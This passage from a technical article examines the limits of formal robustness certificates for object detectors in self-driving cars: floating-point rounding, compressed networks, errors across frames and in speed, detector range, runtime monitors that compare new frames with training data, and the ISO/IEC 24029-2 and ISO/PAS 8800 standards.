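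Given the rule in Cheng's code, a solver should quickly find a counterexample with a negative weight. But ProveSound checks only the mathematical rules, not the code that implements them. Singh and colleagues consider existing tools for proving programs correct unsuitable for the common verification libraries, which are large. A developer could write the right rule in ProveSound's language and still make Cheng's mistake in PyTorch, so the code needs its own tests.

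Rounding is another source of false certificates. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which many networks use, computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines interval propagation on the rounded operations, so the bounds contain every output of the rounded network. This prevents false certificates caused by rounding if the car's chip performs the same operations in the same order.

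Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which verifiers gave wrong answers 3% of the time. The rate should be lower for ordinary queries, where the output is rarely so close to the threshold. Le and Cao also report that in the 2025 verification competition, the same verification sometimes gave different results on different hardware.

The program in the car may differ from the verified one in larger ways. Developers often compress a network for a small chip, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers, and a certificate for the original does not cover the compressed version. Engineers therefore have to verify the compressed network, together with any image processing that the disturbance passes through before reaching it.

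### Time, speed and distance

A certificate covers a single frame, but a vehicle acts on a sequence of frames. Volkswagen Group notes that overlooking a pedestrian for 5 milliseconds may not be a problem, but overlooking one for 10 seconds certainly is. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, a car travels 46 centimetres between frames. A tracker, the program that links detections over time, can usually bridge one missing box, so requiring a certificate for every frame is stricter than necessary.

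Certificates for single frames are too weak to rule out large errors in speed, which the tracker estimates from changes in an object's position. If a certificate allows position errors of up to 0.1 metres, the box around a stationary cyclist can jump 0.2 metres in a thirtieth of a second, which looks like a speed of 6 metres per second. Measuring over a full second reduces the error to 0.2 metres per second, but the vehicle would then react later to a cyclist who swerves. The planner's buffer absorbs errors in position, but the safety case has to deal with errors in speed separately.

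The range of the detector also limits the argument. All the detectors in *COMMIT* performed much worse when the car ahead was 15 metres away. A vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at 43 km/h or less, so even perfect certificates up to that distance would not justify driving towards a stationary car at 50 km/h.

Some driving systems use an end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into driving decisions, so they have no separate detector whose boxes a planner could misinterpret. Lami and Merola (2025), in *Verifying robustness of neural networks in vision-based end-to-end autonomous driving*, developed a framework for testing such networks against image changes too small for a person to notice. They report that it exposes weaknesses and gives probabilistic guarantees on the network's behaviour. A guarantee about a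 steering command bears more directly on the vehicle's motion than one about a box, but a command that stays stable under small image changes can still be wrong.

### Monitors that compare new frames with the training data

A manufacturer cannot certify every frame in advance, but a car can check whether a new frame resembles the training data. Cheng's monitor, described earlier, stores one range of values per neuron, so it accepts unusual combinations of ordinary values. Cheng also describes a version that stores combinations, recording a 1 for each monitored neuron whose value is above its threshold and a 0 otherwise. For each training input, this version compares each neuron's propagated bounds with its threshold. If both bounds are on the same side, the neuron gets a definite 0 or 1. Otherwise, the monitor accepts either.

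In the earlier example, two training inputs had the features (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the monitor missed a new input with the features (0, 1). With thresholds of 0.5, this version stores the patterns 00 and 11, so the new input's pattern, 01, triggers a warning. A finer version uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values.

Loose bounds weaken this monitor as well. If 20 neurons have bounds on both sides of their thresholds, a single training input adds 2²⁰ accepted patterns, or about a million. A data structure called a binary decision diagram can store them without listing each one, but accepting so many patterns makes the monitor much less likely to flag an unusual input.

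In a safety case, such a monitor can support the claim that the certified images represent the road. For this argument to hold, the monitor must warn whenever the detector might fail, but Cheng's guarantee only rules out warnings for inputs close to the training data. False alarms are also still frequent. At 30 frames per second, the 0.125% rate from the laboratory test would mean one every 27 seconds on average. A car cannot slow down or hand over control that often, so it would probably have to wait for several warnings in a row, which would delay its reaction to real problems.

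### What the standards cover

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust. It applies to neural networks in general, not only those in vehicles. It distinguishes four kinds of property: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. A certificate for an object detector mainly concerns stability. A draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods, which would suit guarantees based on sampling and the extension of results from certified images to driving on the road.

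The relevant document for vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds, and addresses the risk that inadequate AI outputs lead to dangerous vehicle behaviour. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO has listed the document as due for revision (stage code 90.92) since February 2026.

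ISO/IEC 24029-2 offers a method for formally proving robustness, and ISO/PAS 8800 provides a framework in which a certificate could be one piece of evidence among others. Neither document's stated scope calls for a formal proof. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object detector and shows how each phase of development, including verification of the AI component, contributes to the assurance argument.

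### Use by carmakers

Published work with carmakers has so far been research. The Audi network that Cheng and colleagues verified was a case study. The French research institute IRT SystemX worked with the carmaker Stellantis on a driving model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle* describes a demonstrator for evaluating such a model's robustness, and its transfer to the institute's partners. It presents the work as evaluation, not formal proof.

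There appears to be no public record of a carmaker using a formal robustness certificate for an object detector in the safety case of a production vehicle. Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases in full, so some may use certificates without disclosing it.
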